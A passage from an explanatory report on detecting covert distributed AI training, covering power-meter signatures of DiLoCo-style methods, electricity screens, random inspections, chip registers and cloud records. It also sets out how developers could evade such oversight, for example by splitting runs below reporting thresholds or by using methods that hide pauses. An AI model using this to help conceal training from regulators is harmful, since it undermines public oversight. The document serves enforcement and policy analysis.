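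A meter that takes a reading every few seconds can show a 16-second dip. Longer pauses would show up even on a billing meter that records only 15-minute averages. The last column gives the most that one pause could change such an average, again assuming chip power falls to 30%.

| Run | Training between exchanges | Pause | Largest reduction in a 15-minute average of chip power |
|---|---|---|---|
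| Example with 10 billion weights, H = 500 | 8.3 minutes | 16 seconds | 1% |
| Covenant-72B | 20 minutes | 70 seconds | 5% |
| INTELLECT-1 | 38 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 39% |
| Orion-100B | 100 minutes | 22 minutes | 70% |

Slow connections therefore help an observer with a slow meter, provided the chips make up much of the load on it. The drop in power would be smaller at the meter than at the chips, because fans and other equipment keep running.

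The end of the pause is a better marker than its beginning. Islands finish their inner steps at slightly different times, so they enter the pause one after another, but they leave it at nearly the same moment. In one of Parshall's tests, a simulated island of 20 kilovolt-amperes on the Berkeley laboratory's supply paused at every exchange, and the detector found 89% of the restarts to within two seconds. But ordinary equipment on the same supply caused 258 abrupt rises in power of similar size every day, so a single restart does not identify a training run.

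Restarts that coincide at several sites would be stronger evidence. At the rate Parshall found, an ordinary step falls within any given four-second window about 1.2% of the time. The chance that three unrelated sites all have one in the same window is less than two in a million. But steps at different sites are not always independent. In neighbouring Caltech buildings, power steps coincided almost twice as often as chance would predict. Nobody has yet recorded the power of several islands during an exchange, so it is unknown how closely their restarts would coincide.

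#### Methods that weaken the dip

Later methods shorten or remove the pause because idle chips waste money. SparseLoCo sends less data, so its dips are brief. Koneputugodage and colleagues propose a method in which part of the exchange happens while the chips compute and part still stops them, which should leave a shorter dip. Their method also lets the islands' copies differ slightly instead of making them all identical every time, so some islands might not pause together.

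Streaming DiLoCo should leave no regular dip in power unless a link is too slow for the allowed delay. In that case, power dips once per model fragment instead of once per round. Decoupled DiLoCo has no pause common to all islands and no restart that would realign them.

Chip failures also cause a smaller initial drop in power when training is spread out. A failure in a synchronous run may drop a 100-megawatt load almost at once, but if that load is split among eight independent islands, the drop is about 12 megawatts. In basic DiLoCo, the first drop is equally small, but the other islands go idle at the next exchange if they have to wait for the failed one.

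### Islands with different hardware

An island with faster chips has a higher step frequency, unless it also has more work in each step. In Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo with two generations of TPU, the slowest islands were 18% slower than the fastest. If the fastest took one step per second, the slowest would have a peak at 0.82 Hz, and the two would drift apart by a full step about every six seconds. Mixed hardware makes it even less likely that the islands' power swings add up, although each island still has a clear rhythm.

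Basic DiLoCo behaves differently over a whole round because the fast islands have to wait for the slowest one. With H = 500, the fast island in this example finishes after 500 seconds and the slow one after 610, so the fast island sits idle for 110 seconds before the exchange starts. Mixed hardware therefore makes the slow dip longer at fast sites, and a site's share of idle time shows how much slower the slowest island is.

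The sites in *PowerScale* have between 10% and 100% of the power they need, and their computing speed falls in proportion. If every site had the same amount of work, a site with full power would spend 90% of each round waiting for a site with 10%. A developer has good reason to avoid this, either by giving slow sites less work or by letting each site run at its own pace. The sites' power use would still dip at the same time under the first approach, but not under the second.

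### Pipelines over slow links

The machines in a pipeline sit idle at different times while they wait for data from their neighbours. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) calls these waits pipeline bubbles. The stages start one after another at the beginning of a batch, so a meter covering the whole pipeline would record power rising in small steps. They also finish one after another, so power would fall gradually at the end.

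The cycle still repeats once per batch if all the machines stop together to update their weights, but SWARM's overlapping updates leave little or no shared pause. A meter on one machine would then mainly record short bursts of work separated by waits, at a pace that depends on both the network and the computation.

Waiting also reduces average power. Over a link with a 100-millisecond delay, Ryabinin and colleagues measured chips computing 72% of the time with larger stages and compression, and 15% without them. With the idle power that *PowerScale* assumes, those chips would draw about 76% and 28% of full power on average. A poorly connected pipeline therefore draws much less power than the same chips would in a data centre, while an efficient one draws closer to what ordinary training does. None of these studies recorded power, so the shape of a real pipeline's power trace remains a guess.

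### Sites that only generate answers

Reinforcement learning can leave most sites running only inference, with no training steps. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes inference demand as more random than training demand. A meter could record a slow cycle if all the chips started a set of answers together and waited for the longest one to finish, but asynchronous systems are built to avoid that wait.

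In INTELLECT-2, only about a fifth of the run's computation followed a training schedule. A detector that labelled the other sites as inference would correctly describe their chips' work but miss that they were part of a training run. Telling these sites apart from ones that serve customers would require other information, such as where their answers go and how often they receive new weights.

### What each kind of meter can still pick up

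Low-communication training affects measurements from a probe on a single chip the least. DiLoCo's inner optimizer updates the weights at every inner step, and that update is the clearest feature in Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings. Software readings should also remain mostly useful, since they track patterns in each chip's power and memory use. Pauses for communication interrupt the patterns that both methods rely on. In INTELLECT-1, these pauses took up 18% of the time, and a short recording made during one would probably look like a recording of an idle chip.

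The table assumes that each site holds one island with several chips and does not smooth its power draw. If several islands share a facility meter, their step peaks partly cancel, but any pauses they share add up. The entries for low-communication methods are inferences. The chip probe and telemetry entries are based on measurements of similar computing, and the pipeline entries are the least certain. The feeder column applies to sites small enough to share a line with other customers.

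| Method | Probe on one chip | Telemetry | Facility meter | Feeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training across sites | Optimizer update in every step | Training pattern | The same step frequency at every site | Step frequency, if the site is large enough to stand out |
| Basic DiLoCo | Optimizer update in every inner step | Training pattern, interrupted by exchanges | Each island's own step frequency and a deep, slow dip shared by all sites | Restarts after exchanges, and step frequency for larger islands |
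| SparseLoCo | Optimizer update in every inner step | Training pattern with short interruptions | Each island's own step frequency and a brief shared dip | Some restarts, and step frequency for larger islands |
| Streaming DiLoCo | Optimizer update in every inner step | Nearly unbroken training pattern | Each island's own step frequency, with little or no slow dip | Step frequency for larger islands |
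| Decoupled DiLoCo | Optimizer update in every inner step | Nearly unbroken training pattern | Each island's own step frequency, with no timing shared between sites | Step frequency for larger islands |
| Pipeline over slow links | Optimizer update for the chip's own layers, with many short waits | Training pattern with more waiting and more network traffic | Bursts and waits, with a weaker rhythm once per batch | Probably only the average load |
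| Generating answers for reinforcement learning | Inference, with no optimizer update | Inference pattern | No step frequency | Only the average load and its slow changes |

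## Finding scattered sites by other evidence

An inspector can use a probe or a meter only after finding the site. Very large data centres are easy to find, but the islands of a low-communication run could sit in ordinary commercial buildings. Researchers disagree about whether authorities could find them from electricity records, chip sales, cloud companies' data and tip-offs.

### Rules that assume large sites

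*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main laws that apply to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for violations. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU threshold.

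Other rules apply to the chips themselves. A US executive order, in force from October 2023 to January 2025, required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That takes about 100,000 H100s, far more than any island discussed so far has.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much lower limits. Its draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, bans training above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10²². Countries would also have to register every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips, or with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s.

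The treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, connected by links of more than 25 Gbit/s, or networked to work on the same job. All the islands of a DiLoCo run would therefore count as one cluster, however far apart they were, but authorities would still have to find them.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because training on so few is slow. They calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think finding those below 100 may become quite difficult. Their timetable allows one day to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents, ten days for those above 1,000,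 100 days for those above 100, and two years for the rest.

Kryś and colleagues argue that distributed training weakens rules of this kind. They warn that developers could use compute structuring, which means splitting a run into parts that each stay below a reporting limit, as money launderers do with large deposits. They also point out that a fully decentralized run would have nobody a government could order to stop it. But they expect chip controls to remain useful, because low-communication training changes how developers use chips without reducing the number they need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic, warning that large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps scaling.

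Rahman found in simulations that a well-funded developer could exceed all of these training thresholds using only sites too small to require registration, though at a higher cost than in one data centre. The evidence is weakest for the largest runs, because Rahman fitted the simulator to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied it to runs with up to 250 times as many copies. Another reason for caution about these runs is that quality fell sharply beyond 16 islands in tests by Horoi and colleagues. The result is more secure for the lower thresholds, which need fewer copies.

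### The steady load of a small site

Rahman also writes that sites below the monitoring threshold would be "undetectable by thermal and electrical means". Scher and colleagues seem to partly agree, since they rate power monitoring as useful only for clusters of 10,000 chips or more. Parshall disagrees. Splitting a run among islands can break up its shared power rhythm, but every island still uses a lot of electricity, day and night.

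Parshall estimates the load of a 16-chip island from the ratings of ordinary servers. A server with eight H100s is rated at 10.2 kilowatts and uses about 80% of that in practice, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Cooling adds between 30% and 110%. If it adds 60%, a middle value, the island draws about 26 kilowatts, the same as 20 average American households. A house with such an island would probably need a second air conditioner running all year, so Parshall considers homes very unlikely sites.

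Newer chips reduce this load. Eight B200s have slightly more computing capacity than 16 H100s but would draw about 18 kilowatts with cooling. A liquid-cooled system of similar capacity would draw about 15 kilowatts. If the registration limit stays at 16 H100-equivalents, the largest unregistered site will become harder to find as chips improve.

An island's load is also unusually steady. The load factor, which is average power divided by peak power over a period, is 1 for a load that never changes and typically about 0.5 for businesses that close at night, as most do. Pauses for exchanging updates lower an island's load factor only a little. INTELLECT-1's chips paused for 18% of the time, in a cycle long enough for some 15-minute readings to fall entirely within training. If a pausing chip's power fell to 30% of its training level, a similar island would have a load factor between 0.87 and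 0.95, depending on whether the cooling and other equipment slowed down too.

About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, so average load alone leaves too many candidates. Load factor narrows the list. In a set of 796 measured buildings that each averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. The same share of all US buildings of that size would be about 3,700. A simulation of the national building stock contained almost no buildings with load factors that high, but it exaggerates daily peaks.

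Neither figure quite fits the smallest islands, because a 16-chip island with its own meter averages 26 kilowatts and Parshall gives no load factors for buildings between 25 and 50 kilowatts. The measured buildings are also mostly universities and public buildings. The approach looks promising, but to know how many innocent customers it would flag, a regulator would need load factors for smaller businesses.

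Parshall also tested a screen that flags a meter if monthly electricity use rises by at least 20% and stays up for six months. On 804 real meters with no island added, it raised 17 false alarms. At that rate, the 1.2 million US accounts large enough to contain a 16-chip island would produce about 26,000 false alarms. When Parshall added islands to buildings whose own load was one to five times the island's, the screen missed 17–26% of them. A stricter version, which also required the load factor to rise, raised only four false alarms but missed roughly half or more of the islands the first version caught. Monthly totals are crude, and Parshall expects more frequent readings to do better.

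Utilities already use similar methods to find smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used more than 2,800 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 3.8 kilowatts, to help find cannabis growers. A 16-chip island uses about seven times as much power. In Chelan County, Washington, the utility watched for lasting jumps in electricity use and had identified 28 unauthorised cryptocurrency mines by early 2018. These searches raise privacy questions, and Sacramento's led to a lawsuit. Parshall notes that American law protects commercial customers less strongly than households.

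### Electricity that no meter bills

A site that bypasses its meter has no unusual bill, but the utility can still find it with an energy balance, which subtracts the electricity that customers' meters record from the electricity that enters a feeder line. Suppose a feeder delivers 4,000 kilowatts, the customers' meters record 3,854, and the utility expects to lose 120 as heat in its lines and transformers. The remaining 26 kilowatts could be going to an unmetered site.

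If the utility's estimate of its losses is wrong by a fifth, the error is 24 kilowatts, almost as large as the island's load. Because errors in the estimated losses change little from one minute to the next, the balance is better at detecting an island that suddenly starts or stops than one that was already running when monitoring began.

Parshall tried the method on meters at Caltech. The load left after subtracting the metered loads typically fluctuated by 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts, so a jump of 26 kilowatts was five to seven times as large. But ordinary jumps of 19–24 kilowatts occurred about once a day, even with readings averaged over one to two minutes. The test covered a single campus with one reading per second. The method may work less well on utility feeders, since an average feeder in British Columbia serves about 1,300 customer meters and utilities usually read such meters far less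 often.

The best precedent is British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, equal to a constant load of 97 megawatts. Parshall estimates from police records that the lighting at one site used 20–32 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip island. At that rate, the stolen power would have supplied 3,000 to 4,800 sites, or perhaps 1,200 to 1,700 if ventilation and cooling also used a lot of power. The provincial utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and reported that theft fell by more than 80%. It also set up 9,116 measurement points, mostly on equipment it already had, so that it could compare the energy supplied to every feeder with the energy metered on it.

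This experience shows that a utility can find many hidden loads of about the right size. But theft had been falling since 2012, and the feeder balance came into use only around 2015, so most of the early improvement came from smart meters and analysis of meter and transformer data. The growers were also stealing electricity, whereas an island that pays for its electricity adds the same amount to the feeder reading and to the customers' total, so the balance does not reveal it.

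### Checking sites at random

Electricity records are least useful when an island shares a meter with a much larger load, such as a factory, hospital or other business. Parshall assumes that a utility would notice an island that used at least 20% as much electricity as this host. Under that assumption, a 16-chip island could go unnoticed only if its host used an average of at least 128 kilowatts. About 235,000 American sites are that large, and inspectors would have to visit some of them to find the islands.

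They wouldn't need to visit them all. If inspectors check n of N candidate places at random, any one island escapes with probability 1 − n/N. For a run with k islands at separate places, the probability of finding at least one is about

P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

Parshall estimates that a run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need 131 islands of 16 H100s. If inspectors make about 2,650 checks a year for two years, they visit 2.3% of the 235,000 places. Each island has a 97.7% chance of escaping, but inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 131. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need 13 islands, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 checks a year for the same chance.

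Splitting a run across more islands makes it easier to discover, even though each island is small. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

A visit can also fail because the inspector does not recognise the equipment or arrives when it is no longer there. If a visit to the right place succeeds with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − d · n/N)^k

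and the number of checks rises by a factor of 1/d, as long as inspectors do not have to visit any place twice. The table gives the checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one 16-chip island within two years.

| Operations in the run | Islands | Checks a year if every visit succeeds | Checks a year if half succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 48,224 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 5,297 |
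| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 534 |

These figures assume that inspectors know the islands' size. If they do not, and must check hosts for islands of every size, the number of checks rises to about 40,000 a year for 10²⁵ operations and 6,700 for 10²⁶.

The 20% rule is also optimistic, because it assumes that electricity records reveal every island above that share, and the monthly screen missed many of them. Adding the missed places to the list of candidates almost doubles the number of checks. If only half the visits also succeed, inspectors would need about 10,000 checks a year for 131 islands, which is still manageable, but more than 90,000 for 13, which is three times the workplace-safety agency's total.

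Random checks work worst near the draft treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that one cluster of 16 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. To have a 95% chance of finding a single island, inspectors would have to visit 95% of the 235,000 places within those two years, or about 112,000 a year. They would need other evidence to enforce a limit that low.

How likely discovery has to be depends on what a developer stands to gain and lose. A developer who weighs only these two things will break the rule if

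P · F < (1 − P) · G

where P is the chance of being caught, F the penalty and G the gain from an undetected run. This is the same as P < G / (G + F). If the gain is worth four times the penalty, inspectors need at least an 80% chance of catching the run to deter it. With many islands, raising the target from 95% to 99% takes about half as many checks again.

Parshall's scheme suits a government searching its own territory with meter data it trusts. It would reassure a rival government much less, because a state hiding its own training run would also control the meters. The scheme also misses sites that generate their own power. International inspections have been far rarer than the scheme requires. For example, Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

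### Tracking chips and limiting sites

A register of AI chips would help even if the electricity data were unreliable. The draft treaty requires each country to list the location, type and quantity of the chips in its registered clusters, with serial numbers where it can, and to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Sales records from chip makers and server companies would help inspectors find missing entries. Rahman considers a register especially useful against scattered runs, because they are less efficient than ordinary training and so need more chips for the same result.

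The main gap is in chips that companies have already sold. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Even the lower number would fill more than 6,000 clusters of 16. Methods that combine different types of hardware, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, also keep older, untracked chips useful for longer.

Future chips could confirm their location. A server at a known place would send a chip a request that only that chip could answer correctly, then time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Several servers could narrow down the position. Current chips lack this feature, and Scher and colleagues think secure mechanisms built into the chip would take two to five years to develop.

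Each DiLoCo island has to hold the whole model, so limiting its memory also limits the model's size. Rahman proposed the 1,280-gigabyte limit that is now part of the treaty's definition and estimates that it would allow a model of about 91 billion weights at each unregistered site. To train an equally good model, a covert developer would need about five times as many sites as without the limit, and a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about 50% more. The extra sites would also make random checks more effective. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if a memory limit is not enough, governments could lower the size at which clusters must be registered, though tracking chips would then become harder and more intrusive.

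Limits on network speed look much less useful. The treaty's 25 Gbit/s limit between machines is several times faster than the 2–5 Gbit/s links in Google's 12-billion-weight run across four US regions. Parshall finds that the treaty's limit would do little to restrict a covert run. An effective limit would have to cover ordinary internet speeds, which Rahman rejects because of the burden on everyone else. Rahman argues that allowing high-speed connections only for approved groups of chips would block DiLoCo's exchanges, but the restriction would have to cover slow connections too.

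### Cloud records and internet traffic

A developer who rents chips leaves records with the cloud company. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to use these records to recognise the parts of a divided run. They assume that fewer than ten companies can provide enough chips for the largest runs and that these companies verify their customers' identities. The companies would also have to share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.

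In the first of the method's two stages, the company compares each job's total operations, operations per second and the speed of the network between its machines with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only one or two counts as possible training. If the legal limit is 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ for a single job, so that the first stage also picks up parts of a larger run.

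The second stage adds up the operations in a customer's suspicious jobs if the jobs follow one another, or if they run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. Suppose a customer runs six jobs of 3 × 10²⁵ operations each. None reaches 10²⁶ alone, but together they perform 1.8 × 10²⁶. If the data passing between them exceeds the threshold, the company flags the customer for inspection.

Seferis and Fist argue that low-communication training would still exchange enough data to stand out, and existing runs support this. A contributor who stayed for the whole Covenant-72B run would have uploaded about 11 terabytes, in about 5,500 rounds of about 2 gigabytes each, at fairly regular intervals. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently, and that many small jobs would be harder to detect than a few large ones.

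They reached their conclusion by reasoning about possible cases and did not test the method on real cloud records. The assumption of fewer than ten companies is also less secure for low-communication training, because a company that cannot host the largest runs could still host a small island. Kryś and colleagues also warn that detection will be difficult unless cloud companies share information. Even a perfect system would miss chips that the developer owns and keeps elsewhere, so it could complement a search of electricity records but not replace it.

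Internet providers could also look for training traffic. *The Closing Window* lists this as a possible response but notes that a capable developer might defeat it. Rahman rates it very weak because most internet traffic is encrypted and a small island may exchange no more data than an ordinary household connection can carry. A cloud company would have an easier task because it knows which customer runs each job and how many chips the job uses, while an internet provider would have to pick out a few connections among millions.

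In 2021, the communications regulator in China's Jiangsu province found 4,502 internet addresses involved in cryptocurrency mining by looking for traffic to mining pools, the services through which miners combine their work. An open training run whose participants connect through a public address could be found in a similar way, but a private run may have no known address to look for. Even in the easier case of mining, China's ban had limited success. Researchers at Cambridge estimated that China still had 22.3% of the world's Bitcoin mining capacity in September 2021.

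### People, purchases and inspections

A scattered run needs more people than a single data centre. Parshall estimates that each 16-chip island would need about one hands-on repair a year, so 131 islands would keep at least one or two technicians busy. Electricians, internet installers and building staff might also notice unusual equipment, and any of these people could report it. Rahman recommends rewards for whistleblowers, modelled on a US financial regulator's programme that pays 10–30% of the resulting penalty. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal exports of AI chips.

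Authorities could also use financial records to trace large purchases of chips and electrical equipment. Investigators already look for groups of small bank transactions that belong together. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing data-centre technicians and selling chips undercover. None of these methods depends on how often the sites exchange updates.

Rahman compares the main measures as follows. The ratings are judgements, and no one has tested the measures against a covert training run.

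| Measure | Against private developers | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

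None of these measures gets a high rating against states. A government can protect its own project from domestic investigators, and a foreign reward scheme may not reach the people who work on it. Rahman therefore recommends combining several of them. Memory limits and registers force a covert developer to use more sites or more chips, which gives whistleblowers and inspectors more chances to find one.

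### From a steady load to a training run

A steady load of 26 kilowatts may justify inspecting a site, but it does not prove that anyone is training a model there. Servers that answer customers' requests can also run day and night, as can cryptocurrency mines. About 116,000 commercial buildings in the United States reported having a data-centre room in 2018. Power draw that rises and falls at a plausible frequency for training steps would be stronger evidence, but still not proof.

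Inspectors on site can count the chips and compare them with the register. They can then use a chip probe or telemetry to tell whether the chips are training. That test would not expose a site that only generates answers for reinforcement learning.

Even when the chips are clearly training, Rahman doubts that a regulator could always prove that they belong to a larger run. A 16-chip island may be training a small, legal model of its own. Network logs, stored updates and interviews with staff could connect it to other sites. Rahman recommends coordinating inspections across the suspected network instead of visiting its sites one by one, because a run that uses Decoupled DiLoCo can continue without some of its islands.
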